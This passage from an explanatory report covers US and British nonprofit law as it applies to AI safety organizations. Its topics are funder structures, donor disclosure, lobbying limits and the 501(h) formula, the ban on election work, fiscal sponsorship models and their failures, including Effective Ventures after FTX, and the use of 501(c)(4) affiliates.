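Whatever its tax treatment, a group that relies on one funder is exposed if that funder changes its priorities. Client fees can reduce that dependence. Epoch AI has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as for government bodies and an investment firm. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donations don't subsidize its clients, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner. Charity law allows this kind of work within the limits on research for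 companies. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones.

### The legal forms of the main funders

Coefficient Giving is as much an adviser as a fund. For most of its history, under the name Open Philanthropy, it was an LLC whose staff chose grants for other entities to pay. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They gave it through their private foundation, Good Ventures, through a donor-advised fund, and through a separate 501(c)(4). This arrangement lets a funder choose the entity that suits each recipient. The 501(c)(4) can pay for lobbying, which the foundation can't, while a grant from the donor-advised fund helps a charity pass the public support test.

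The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommends grants that others pay for, and METR thanks it for its "recommendations". The fund's largest backer has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A charity that receives one of these grants would need to know who paid it, and from what kind of account, before counting it as public support. Donors who spend their own money directly can also support companies and lobbying, but they generally can't deduct those payments.

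The OpenAI Foundation is a 501(c)(3). The word "Foundation" in a name has no legal meaning, and before OpenAI's 2025 conversion the nonprofit filed its returns as a public charity. It can make grants to charities, and to companies for charitable purposes, but it can't fund election campaigns. Whether its grants count in full toward a recipient's public support test depends on its current classification, which recipients of large grants would need to check. Because the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, a group that refuses money from AI companies also has to decide whether that policy covers the Foundation's grants.

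The table shows what each source of money can generally pay for.

| Source of money | Counts toward a charity's public support | Can fund companies and 501(c)(4)s | Can pay for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Up to 2% of total support | Yes, for charitable purposes, with expenditure responsibility | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Ordinarily in full | Yes, for charitable purposes, with expenditure responsibility | Only within the sponsor's own limit |
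| Publicly supported charity | In full, unless a donor earmarked the money | Yes, for charitable purposes | Only within its own limit |
| 501(c)(4) | Up to 2% of total support | Yes, if it serves the funder's purpose | Yes |
| Individual or privately owned LLC | Up to 2% of total support | Yes, generally without a deduction | Yes, without a deduction |

### What the public can learn about donors

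Public charities and social welfare organizations file Form 990 each year, and the public copy omits donors' names. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, and Chung notes that the names of large donors on it are public. A sponsored project has no donor list of its own. Tax law does not require taxable LLCs or public benefit corporations to publish the names of their investors or grantmakers.

An outsider can often identify a charity's donors by checking the tax returns of organizations that make grants. Private foundations list every grant on their returns, and public charities list most grants above $5,000 to US organizations. This method fails for donor-advised funds, because the sponsor's return lists the recipient but not the person who recommended the grant. In the invented example, giving the $8 million through a donor-advised fund would raise the charity's public support to 92% but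 also hide who gave the money.

Schedule A of Form 990 shows how far a charity depends on large donors. It gives the charity's public support percentage and the total amount that the 2% cap excluded. A low percentage is good evidence of concentrated private funding, but a high one is weaker evidence of broad support because a single donor-advised fund can produce it.

A charity whose tax year is the calendar year has until May 2027, or November with an extension, to report a grant it received in October 2026 on its official return. Donated services do not count as contributions, so free use of an AI company's models might not be reported as one. For these reasons, a reader can learn more from a voluntary list like Epoch AI's than from the return.

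The disclosure rules are in dispute. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their large donors' names. Chung thinks Congress would have more room to demand disclosure, because it could make this a condition of the tax exemption. A privacy group has challenged the IRS's donor reporting rule in federal court on free speech grounds, according to Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*. Some members of Congress want to require more disclosure. Cohn's *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (2026) describes a House committee hearing to advance legislation that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding. Another bill, H.R. 9721, would require charities to disclose more about the projects they sponsor and would tax "improper conduit arrangements", according to Nonprofit Law Blog's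 *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026).

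## How much a charity may lobby, and what does not count

Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, but a public charity can lobby with its other money, up to a limit. The limit is looser than it looks because tax law defines lobbying narrowly. A charity can usually publish a balanced study that endorses a bill, advise regulators or warn the public about AI in general without any of it counting as lobbying.

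### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Direct lobbying means trying to persuade lawmakers, and grassroots lobbying means trying to get the public to press them. The most precise definitions are in a Treasury regulation, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. These definitions apply to charities that have made the 501(h) election, which replaces a vague test with a spending formula.

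Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require AI companies to report serious accidents to a federal agency. A charity lobbies directly if it communicates with a legislator or a legislator's staff, refers to the bill and expresses a view on it. An email telling a Senate aide that the bill "would fill a dangerous gap" counts as lobbying, even if it doesn't ask the senator to vote for the bill. The same email to an official outside Congress who is helping to write the bill counts only if its main purpose is to influence the legislation.

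Grassroots lobbying also requires a reference to specific legislation and a view on it, but the charity must encourage its audience to act as well. It can do that in four ways:

- telling people to contact legislators, or to contact another official, such as the president, about the bill;
- giving a legislator's address, phone number or similar details;
- providing a petition, postcard or form letter;
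- naming legislators who oppose the bill, are undecided, represent the reader or sit on the committee that will consider it.

A blog post that does no more than praise the accident bill and say Congress should pass it is therefore not lobbying. If the charity adds "call your senator", the post becomes grassroots lobbying.

"Specific legislation" includes a proposal that no legislator has introduced, if the charity supports or opposes it. A charity that asks New Yorkers to demand a state law modeled on a California AI law is lobbying even if New York has no such bill. In a ballot initiative, the voters count as the legislature, so an advertisement saying "vote yes" is direct lobbying. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative starts negotiating it with other countries. Before then, a charity can probably call for a treaty on advanced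 AI without lobbying, unless it also asks Congress to pass a resolution supporting the treaty.

A stricter rule applies to paid advertising on television, radio, and billboards and in general newspapers and magazines. If an advertisement takes a position on a highly publicized bill within two weeks before a vote, the IRS presumes it is grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action. The rule's list of media is decades old and does not include online advertising.

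### The substantial part test and the 501(h) formula

A charity that makes no election falls under a test that Congress enacted in 1934. Lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities, but no rule sets a percentage. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including money spent and staff and volunteer time. Chung cites cases in which courts accepted lobbying of between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending. Courts have also considered how important lobbying is to the charity's purpose and whether it is continuous, so a charity can't treat 5% as safe. The test also defines lobbying more loosely, so articles that urge the public to react to general policy positions can count even if they mention no bill.

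The 501(h) election is available to public charities other than churches. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity can file the election form at any time during the tax year it covers, and the election continues until the charity revokes it. The formula in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* lets the charity spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. This allowance cannot exceed $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Up to a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying.

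The first three bands add up to $225,000, which makes the limit easy to calculate for a larger charity.

| Annual spending | Calculation | Total lobbying allowed | Share of spending | Of which grassroots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $225,000 + 5% of $500,000 | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $10m | $225,000 + 5% of $8.5m | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $50m | Capped | $1m | 2% | $250,000 |

The spending in the first column includes administration and lobbying, but not the cost of a separate fundraising unit. The lobbying figure has to cover lobbyists' salaries, the cost of preparing lobbying materials and a share of overhead, so $250,000 might pay for one or two people working full time.

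The formula lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. Ten independent charities that each spend $1 million could together spend $1.75 million on lobbying, while one charity with the same combined budget could spend only $650,000. A large charity can't raise its limit by splitting up, because the IRS treats charities as one if one controls another's positions on legislation or if their boards overlap enough. A sponsored project shares its sponsor's limit.

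For most AI safety charities, the election looks like an easy choice. It sets a dollar limit they can budget against, and unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count toward it, although money spent recruiting and training them for a petition drive does. The case is weaker for a charity with a $50 million budget. Congress set the $1 million cap in 1976 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to more than $5 million by now. Without the election, that charity could spend $2.5 million on lobbying and argue that 5% of its budget is insubstantial, but it would risk its exemption on an uncertain test.

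### Penalties for lobbying too much

A charity under the 501(h) formula owes a 25% tax on its excess lobbying spending. If it exceeds both the total limit and the grassroots limit, it pays the tax only on the larger excess. For example, if the $10 million charity spends $750,000 on lobbying, including $200,000 on grassroots work, it exceeds the total limit by $100,000 and the grassroots limit by $37,500, so it owes 25% of $100,000, or $25,000.

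The charity would lose its exemption only if its spending, averaged over four years, exceeded 150% of either limit, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025). If its budget stayed at $10 million, it could average up to $975,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $243,750 on grassroots lobbying, and keep its exemption. It would still owe tax each year on spending above the limits.

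A charity that has not made the election can lose its exemption after a single year of substantial lobbying, and it then owes 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption, can owe another 5%.

### What does not count

The most useful exception for a research group is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. A study can take a side and still qualify if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. In one of the regulation's examples, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it and names undecided senators on the committee. It isn't lobbying because it also covers the pesticide's advantages, but it would be if it told readers to write to those senators.

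A "fact sheet" on the same subject fails because it leaves out the evidence against its conclusion. If an AI safety charity published a study recommending licensing for developers of the largest models, the study would likewise need to discuss the cost to those developers and the evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The charity can send the study to legislators, but it can't distribute it only to people who already agree with it.

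A study can later become grassroots lobbying if the charity mails it out with a request that readers contact legislators. The charity can prevent this by first distributing the study widely without the request, for example to universities and newspapers. Even if it doesn't, only costs it paid in the six months before the first lobbying use can count as lobbying. Research never becomes direct lobbying under this rule. If an unrelated group uses the study in its own campaign, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence that the two groups cooperated before it can count the study's cost as lobbying by the charity that produced it.

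Discussing broad problems doesn't count as lobbying either, even if Congress is considering bills on the same subject. A charity can tell legislators and the public that AI might help terrorists build biological weapons, as long as it doesn't discuss the merits of a particular bill or urge people to contact legislators.

Advice that a government body requests in writing is also exempt. Under govinfo's *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a regulation for private foundations that the rules for charities borrow from, the request must come from a committee or other body as a whole, and the answer must be available to all its members. A letter from one senator or a phone call from the senator's staff is not enough. The charity can give its opinion of a bill if the committee asks for it or if the opinion relates directly to the information requested. Unsolicited testimony that takes a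 position on a bill is direct lobbying.

Comments on agency rules don't count as lobbying, because an agency is not a legislature. For example, if a state passes a law on licensing day care providers and an organization sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules a week later, the organization isn't lobbying. A charity could likewise propose rules to an agency that has to decide which AI models a new safety law covers. It could also ask a member of Congress to write to the agency about the rules.

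Technical standards get similar treatment. The regulation describes an organization that writes a safety code for electrical wiring. Electricians use the code widely, several states have made it mandatory, and the organization sometimes lobbies for its adoption. The cost of writing the code doesn't count as lobbying, because the main purpose was public safety, but the cost of lobbying for its adoption does. A charity that helps a standards body write tests for dangerous AI capabilities would be in a similar position if developers used the tests. The comparison would be much weaker if the charity wrote the standard mainly so that a legislator could copy it into a bill.

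Finally, a self-defense exception lets a charity lobby freely on legislation that might affect its existence, its powers and duties, its tax exemption or its donors' deductions. A fiscal sponsor could probably use the exception to oppose H.R. 9721, the bill that would require charities to disclose more about their sponsored projects. The exception doesn't cover bills that affect only the scope of a charity's future activities, so a charity couldn't use it to ask Congress for more money for AI safety research.

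### Typical AI safety outputs

The table applies these rules to a charity that has made the 501(h) election.

| Output | Is it lobbying? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI-assisted cyberattacks that mentions no legislation | No | Sending legislators a one-sided version that endorses a bill |
| Balanced study that recommends a pending bill | No | Asking readers to contact legislators |
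| Two-page brief urging Senate staff to support a bill | Direct | A written request from the committee for the charity's views |
| Model bill sent to a state legislator with a recommendation to introduce it | Direct | A written request from a legislative committee for a draft |
| Open letter to Congress supporting a named bill | Direct, and also grassroots if the public can sign it | Publishing it as a general statement, without sending it to legislators or asking readers to act |
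| Petition to Congress for "safe AI", with no specific proposal | No | Using a slogan that people widely associate with a particular bill |
| Briefing for a government AI safety institute on test results | No | Making its main purpose to shape a bill that the institute is helping to write |
| Comments on an agency's proposed rule | No | Asking Congress to overturn the rule |
| Testimony for or against a bill | Direct, unless the committee asked for it in writing | Limiting the testimony to the general problem |
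| Billboard supporting a state ballot measure | Direct | Replacing it with a balanced analysis of the measure |

Whether a model bill counts as lobbying depends on how the charity uses it. If the charity posts the bill on its website without asking readers to do anything, the post doesn't meet the definition of grassroots lobbying. If a staff member emails the bill to a legislator and recommends it, the email is direct lobbying, and part of the cost of drafting the bill may also count as lobbying.

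### The ban on election work

A 501(c)(3) charity can't take part in election campaigns. It can't endorse or oppose a candidate, give money to a campaign or publish material that favors one side. It can lose its tax exemption for any amount of campaign work. It also owes a tax of 10% of what it spent, plus 100% if it doesn't correct the spending in time. Chung adds that managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe 2.5% of it, up to $5,000 for each expenditure.

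A charity can register voters, host debates and publish candidates' answers to questions, as long as it treats all candidates alike. The IRS looks for subtle bias, which a single-issue group can easily show. A voter guide that covers only AI policy could look biased because it leaves out other issues the public cares about. A charity also shouldn't rate candidates or compare their answers with its own positions. It has more freedom to report how legislators voted. The IRS once approved a charity's newsletter that listed votes on its issues, partly because the newsletter went to a small regular readership and wasn't timed to an election. Staff can support candidates in their own time, but not in the charity's publications or at its events.

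The ban on endorsing candidates is being challenged in a court case about churches. The IRS agreed with a group of Christian ministries not to enforce it against churches, but a federal judge refused to approve the deal, according to The Christian Post's *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026). The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates* reports that the Justice Department has asked an appeals court to overturn the decision. The department told the court that it largely agrees with the religious groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). Because the case is unresolved and concerns churches, an AI safety charity would be unwise to rely on it to endorse a candidate.

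### The policy work these rules favor

The rules restrict a charity's spending on mobilizing the public much more than its spending on supplying expertise. A $10 million charity could spend its entire budget on balanced policy studies, comments on regulations and technical standards without using any of its lobbying allowance. It could spend at most $162,500 a year on a national campaign asking people to call Congress about an AI bill.

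The tax rules also favor work with the executive branch over work with Congress. A charity could spend months pressing White House staff for an executive order without any of that work counting as lobbying under tax law, because an executive order isn't legislation. The work might still count under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a separate federal law. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, a guide from the law firm Venable, explains that this act covers contacts with senior executive officials about rules, executive orders and government policy. A charity may have to register if an employee spends more than 20% of their time on lobbying as the act defines it. Public comments on a proposed rule are exempt, but a private meeting with a senior official may not be. Registration is therefore not good evidence that a charity is near its tax limit on lobbying.

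Before anyone has proposed a bill, a charity can argue publicly for government action on AI without using any of its lobbying allowance. When a bill reaches a close vote, a short message to the right legislators may do more good than another study, but it counts against the allowance. A charity that expects to work on many such votes has a good reason to add a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit.

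### Charities that stop well short of the limit

Tax rules alone don't determine how charities behave, since many research groups don't use the exceptions fully or spend close to their lobbying allowance. Epoch AI says it does no lobbying, takes no position on AI policy and makes no policy recommendations, though it will describe a policy's consequences. For instance, it might estimate how many developers a regulation would cover if it applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It might add that the threshold would have to rise over time to keep that number small.

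This policy is much stricter than the law, and the limit on lobbying seems to explain very little of it. Epoch AI could publish a balanced study that recommended a particular threshold, send it to every member of Congress and still not be lobbying. Its stated reason is that it wants to provide trustworthy data without pushing an agenda, and its staff disagree about how society should handle AI. Neutrality may also help it work for both governments and AI companies, though it doesn't give that as a reason.

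The limit probably matters more to a public campaigner like MIRI, because the formula's tightest restriction is on asking people to press for particular legislation.

Many charities avoid lobbying. In a 2023 study for Independent Sector, a coalition of nonprofits and funders, researchers found that only one in four charities had ever formally lobbied, while three in four had reported at least some lobbying in 2000. Writing in The Conversation, the researchers say they think misunderstanding of the law is one cause of the decline. The drop is suspiciously large, because a charity that lobbied in 2000 would still count in 2023 as having lobbied. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two surveys, or from staff who don't know their organization's history or don't think of a meeting with a legislator as lobbying.

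Other evidence suggests that many charities don't know the rules or find them too much trouble. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had made the 501(h) election, although the form is only one page long. Many of the rest may never lobby and so don't need it. The researchers describe fines and loss of exemption for lobbying as extremely rare, so fear of punishment is a poor reason to abstain.

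Outsiders can check a charity's reported lobbying on Schedule C of its annual return, which shows whether the charity has made the election. If it has, the schedule lists its direct and grassroots lobbying spending for the year and totals for up to four years. If it hasn't, the charity must describe its lobbying in words, including unpaid work. Exempt work doesn't appear on the schedule, so a charity with a blank schedule may still influence policy.

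### British charity law

The law in England and Wales restricts lobbying according to an organization's purpose, with no spending formula. A charity cannot have a political purpose, such as changing the law or government policy in Britain or abroad, but it can campaign for such changes to achieve a charitable purpose. In 1981 the High Court refused charity status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because the trust's purposes included pressing governments to release prisoners and change their laws. The judge accepted that the trust's research on human rights could have been charitable on its own.

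A group founded to secure a legal ban on superintelligent AI would therefore probably not qualify as a charity. But a charity founded to educate the public about the risks of AI could campaign for the same ban, if its trustees reasonably believed this would serve its educational purpose. The Charity Commission, the regulator, allows a charity to devote most or all of its resources to political activity for a time, but political activity can't be its only continuing activity. As in the United States, a charity can't support a political party or candidate.

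American law once took a similar approach. Kindell and Reilly, in *Lobbying Issues*, a training text for IRS staff, recount a 1930 case about the American Birth Control League, which ran a free clinic and lobbied to repeal laws against contraception. The court said that a charity could seek changes in the law that its main work required, but it ruled against the League because nothing showed that the League's lobbying was meant only to free the clinic from legal obstacles. Four years later, Congress limited the amount of lobbying instead.

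US law still has a version of the purpose rule. If a group's main objective can be achieved only through legislation and it campaigns for that objective, it can't be a 501(c)(3), however little it spends on lobbying. A group founded solely to win a statutory ban on superintelligence therefore couldn't be a charity in the US or Britain. A charity with a broader purpose could campaign for the ban in either country, but only an American one would have to stay within a lobbying budget.

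## Working under a fiscal sponsor

A new AI safety group can put off setting up its own charity by joining a fiscal sponsor, which usually keeps a percentage of the group's income. Apollo Research and Epoch AI started under the same sponsor.

Sponsorship also helps a group that has only one large funder. Epoch reported $1.96 million in funding in its first annual report, all from one Open Philanthropy grant. An independent charity that kept relying so heavily on one donor might eventually fail the public support test. A sponsored project doesn't have to pass the test itself, because its grants count as part of the sponsor's support.

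### Model A and Model C

In the type of fiscal sponsorship that lawyers call Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. Superbloom, an American sponsor, sets out typical Model A terms in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026). The project's staff become Superbloom's employees, and Superbloom bears full legal liability for what they do. It also owns the project's intellectual property unless a written agreement provides otherwise.

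Under Model C, the project is a separate entity that receives grants from the sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy charity, uses this model. According to FAS's *Forging Partnerships and Expanding Impact*, the project keeps its work when the sponsorship ends. The sponsor must still make sure the money serves a charitable purpose, because the donors' tax deductions depend on it.

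| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the project | Part of the sponsor | Separate entity |
| Who employs the staff and signs contracts | Sponsor | Project |
| Who owns the research | Sponsor, unless they agree otherwise | Project |
| Who answers a lawsuit | Sponsor | Mainly the project |
| Typical fee | 10–15% of revenue | 4–9% of revenue |

The fees in the table come from Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Model C costs less because the sponsor does little beyond processing donations. The project has to run its own payroll and file its own tax returns, which is much of the work a small research team hopes to avoid.

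### One grant from funder to project

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give $200,000 to AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers to the field. Of that, $110,000 was a pledge to match other donations. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Ashgro, a charity that sponsors AI safety projects, as the grant's recipient. Ashgro was to receive all or part of eight grants in that round, worth about $1.6 million.

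Suppose a similar project receives the full $200,000. The funder pays Ashgro, which records the money under the project's name. Ashgro's *FAQs* gives a usual fee of 5% to 10% of revenue. An 8% fee would be $16,000, leaving $184,000. Ashgro uses Model A and hires the project's leader. A $100,000 salary would add $7,650 in employer payroll taxes, leaving $76,350 for everything else. The leader can check the balance online.

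Rethink Priorities, the research charity that sponsored Epoch AI and Apollo, would charge more for the same grant. Its fees typically start at 14%, or $28,000 if it charges them on the whole grant. Its *Special Projects* page lists services beyond bookkeeping, including running hiring rounds and helping staff get visas. Convergence Analysis offers a cheaper service, described in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, for about 7% of spending, or roughly $13,000, but its projects recruit and manage their own teams. Convergence Analysis only takes projects that spend at least $100,000 a year.

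### What the sponsor controls

Under Model A, the sponsor's board has the final say over the project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose receiving charity in 2025 was Rethink Priorities, described itself on its website's *Governance* page as accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. According to Northeastern's guide, some sponsors closely oversee a project's activities and restrict its spending, while others leave daily decisions to its leaders.

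The sponsor's control matters most when a project's work is unusual or risky. If an AI company offers a project early access to a model, the sponsor has to sign the agreement and take on any duty of confidentiality. If the project wants to hire someone from abroad, the sponsor has to apply for the visa. The project's staff are the sponsor's employees, so the sponsor's communications policy covers them. A lawsuit over one project's report could threaten money the sponsor holds for its other projects, so the sponsor has good reason to read the report before publication.

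A sponsor can limit the damage from lawsuits by putting a project in an LLC it owns, an arrangement called Model L. The project wouldn't get its own lobbying limit, because the IRS normally treats such an LLC as part of the sponsor.

### How one project can use up another's lobbying limit

All the projects inside a Model A sponsor share one lobbying limit. If a sponsor has made the 501(h) election and spends $5 million a year across its projects, it can spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, including up to $100,000 on asking the public to contact legislators.

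One of the sponsor's projects has a $2 million budget and spends $330,000 on lobbying, including $90,000 on a public campaign. As an independent charity, it could have spent only $250,000 on lobbying. A second project has a $1 million budget and could have spent $175,000 as an independent charity, but only $70,000 of the sponsor's shared limit remains, of which at most $10,000 can go to public campaigns.

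If the second project spends $175,000 anyway, the sponsor exceeds its limit by $105,000 and owes $26,250 in tax. If the sponsor's lobbying averaged more than $600,000 a year over four years, it would lose its exemption, and every project inside it would lose the benefit. Before signing with a sponsor, a policy group should therefore ask for a lobbying allowance in dollars and ask what the other projects plan to spend on lobbying.

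A project should also ask what its sponsor counts as lobbying. Ashgro says it can't support election candidates and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation. Its example of influencing legislation is publishing a paper in support of proposed AI safety legislation. Under the 501(h) rules, however, a balanced paper that endorses a bill usually isn't lobbying. Ashgro allows nonpartisan research and analysis, so it may well accept such a paper, but a project would need to check.

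### Effective Ventures after the collapse of FTX

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that sponsored many of the best-known groups in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. In November 2022 the charities housed 11 projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. That month FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and major donor, collapsed amid fraud.

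The sponsor was badly prepared. Zach Robinson, who became head of the American charity in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that neither charity had a chief executive before the collapse. The one in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered only the projects operating in Britain. No policy set out what would happen if one project endangered the others. The board members put in more time than most nonprofit boards do, but had to divide it among about a dozen projects.

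The two charities paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503 in a settlement, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, published in December 2023, explains that the money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The Charity Commission (2024) closed its inquiry into the British charity in May 2024. According to Robinson, the Commission noted weak processes but no major problems in practice.

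Sharing a legal entity still had drawbacks for the projects. On legal advice, Effective Ventures temporarily restricted what staff and board members could say in public, and loosened the policy only gradually. It also decided to stop sponsoring projects and gave the existing ones one to two years to leave. By the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the Centre for the Governance of AI was receiving grants through its own corporation.

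### Do shared legal entities discourage frank speech?

A month before Effective Ventures announced this plan, Elizabeth (2023) argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, that such arrangements make groups too cautious. Projects in one entity share lawsuits and bad publicity, she reasoned, so each has to consider the others before it takes a risk, and the simplest response is to take fewer risks. Even a risk that everyone would accept takes time to negotiate, and busy people may drop the idea.

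Elizabeth's main example is a project leader at Effective Ventures who wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue and was willing to take the risk, but someone at the sponsor refused permission. When Elizabeth checked the story, the leader conceded that the comments might have been too angry to publish and that the sponsor might have agreed if pressed. The leader then felt unable to tell the story under their own name without consulting colleagues. Elizabeth also cites a report that Effective Ventures told the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, not to publish his reflections on FTX.

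She also worried that people who deal with sponsored projects get used to checks from organizations they don't recognize. One of her own grants from FTX's charitable fund came from a company called North Dimensions, and she didn't question it. She later learned that FTX had bought the company to use its bank account.

Replies on the forum were mixed. Ozzie Gooen, whose research group had stopped running its own operations and joined Rethink Priorities, had seen no such problems there. He thought Effective Ventures was unusually unprepared and that a good sponsor sets a minimum standard for a project's finances. Elizabeth answered that Effective Ventures had also approved everything until the crisis, so a lack of problems at another sponsor proved little. An anonymous commenter argued that more caution was good after FTX, and that MacAskill's silence may have protected the investigation.

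Commenters on Elizabeth's post on the LessWrong forum disagreed about the alternatives to fiscal sponsorship. One estimated that getting charity status takes about four hours of extra work, plus a wait of several months. Another replied that this is only easy for people who already know how. A third thought more founders should start public benefit corporations instead.

Elizabeth's examples are few, and nearly all come from one sponsor in a crisis. An independent charity facing claims from a bankrupt donor would probably have received the same legal advice to stay quiet. But Robinson's later account confirms that the restrictions covered staff generally, and a legally separate project would have made its own decision. Elizabeth concludes that sponsorship suits short projects and new groups better than several large organizations together. That seems right to me only with a qualification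 about risk, because two large projects doing similar, low-risk work pose much less risk to each other than a group that investigates misconduct poses to a grantmaker.

### Sponsors that lost their projects' money

Effective Ventures stayed open long enough for its projects to leave in an orderly way. Other sponsors have closed while holding money that their projects needed. None of the cases below involved AI safety, but the same could happen to any Model A project, because its balance is only an entry in the sponsor's books.

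The largest case is the International Humanities Center, a California sponsor of more than 200 projects. More than $1 million in donations never reached the projects, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme*. The center probably spent much of the money on its own older bills, and a staff member allegedly embezzled a six-figure sum. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that the Afghan Women's Mission lost $404,000 meant for schools, health care and emergency relief. A climate group lost $88,000 that had been funding four staff, and volunteers took over its office.

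In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vanishing Act*, the first warning for a biological research station was that its requests for money were taking a month. Its manager emailed the center's leaders twice and got no answer, then learned that some projects had received a letter about the center's insolvency.

Similar failures came before and after. Adler & Colvin's *Doing Right by the Projects* mentions Media Network, a documentary film sponsor that collapsed in 1997. In Philadelphia, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers lost more than $400,000, and a career program it sponsored had to close, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*.

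A project can check for some of this danger before it joins. NEO Law Group's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2025) warns about boards that don't understand the sponsor's finances or see sponsorship mainly as a source of income. A project should ask for the latest audit and compare the sponsor's cash with the total it owes its projects. If a sponsor owes its projects $3 million and has $2 million in the bank, it is probably spending one project's grant on another's bills. The project's online balance wouldn't reveal this, because it shows what the sponsor owes the project, not whether it has the cash.

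### When and how to leave

Late payments or missing accounts are reasons to leave a sponsor quickly. Other reasons develop as a project grows. Epoch AI began in April 2022, left its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, in early 2025, and spent $5 million that year. A 14% fee on that spending would have been $700,000, enough to hire several operations staff, although Rethink Priorities' fees vary with a project's size. Leaving also gave Epoch AI its own board.

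Apollo Research launched in 2023 and left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 because it wanted to raise money from investors. A policy group might leave because it needs a larger share of its sponsor's lobbying limit than the sponsor can give it.

Sponsors disagree about how long projects should stay. Anti Entropy expects projects in its program to become independent within 6 to 24 months. Panorama Global's *Fiscal Sponsorship vs. 501(c)(3)* argues that sponsorship can be the right permanent arrangement, though Panorama earns fees from projects that stay.

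Leaving a Model A sponsor usually involves these steps:

1. Read the exit terms. The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information* recommends that the original agreement cover termination, access to funds and ownership of intellectual property. A project has the most power to negotiate these terms before it joins.
2. Set up the new organization and recruit a board. Panorama puts the average wait for an IRS decision on charity status at more than six months, so the project should apply well before it plans to leave. Moving to another sponsor is faster.
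3. Ask funders to approve the move, and agree with the sponsor on how much money to transfer and how much to hold back for unpaid bills.
4. Transfer the research, data, website and contracts in writing. AI companies may need to sign new access agreements.
5. Move the staff to the new employer on a fixed date, with visas, insurance and payroll already in place.

The third and fourth steps are harder if the new organization is a company, because it has to pay a fair price for what it takes, as Apollo Research did for its intellectual property. Apollo planned for the nonprofit side to spend the remaining donations on the original mission, for example by supporting other work on AI evaluations. Apollo had told its philanthropic funders from the start that it might become a company.

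## Adding an advocacy nonprofit or political committee

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its allowance, or to support candidates at all, needs a second organization. The usual choice is a social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), that shares the charity's staff and office. Some groups also set up a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors.

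### What a 501(c)(4) may do

Because a 501(c)(4) has no lobbying limit, it can draft an AI bill, pay lobbyists to promote the bill and use television ads to ask viewers to call their senators. It can also endorse candidates and buy ads supporting them, as long as election work isn't its primary activity. A 501(c)(4) that is incorporated, as most are, can't give money to federal candidates or coordinate its election ads with them.

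The limit on election work is vague. The tax code says a 501(c)(4) must operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but under Treasury regulations that means "primarily", and neither sets a percentage. *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (Tuck, Dickerson and Reid, 2025) says that IRS guidance and past practice suggest a ceiling of 40% of yearly spending. Under that ceiling, a group that spends $10 million a year could put $4 million into elections, but the IRS looks at all the circumstances and doesn't promise that 40% is safe.

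A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections also owes a 21% tax on that spending or on its net investment income, whichever is smaller. If the $10 million group earned $200,000 in interest, it would owe about $42,000.

Two court rulings with opposing implications have made the limit less certain. In September 2025, a federal district court in Washington ruled for Freedom Path, a group the IRS had denied 501(c)(4) status. The court held that the IRS's test for political activity was unconstitutionally vague as applied to that group. The test still applies to other groups, but they can now make the same argument.

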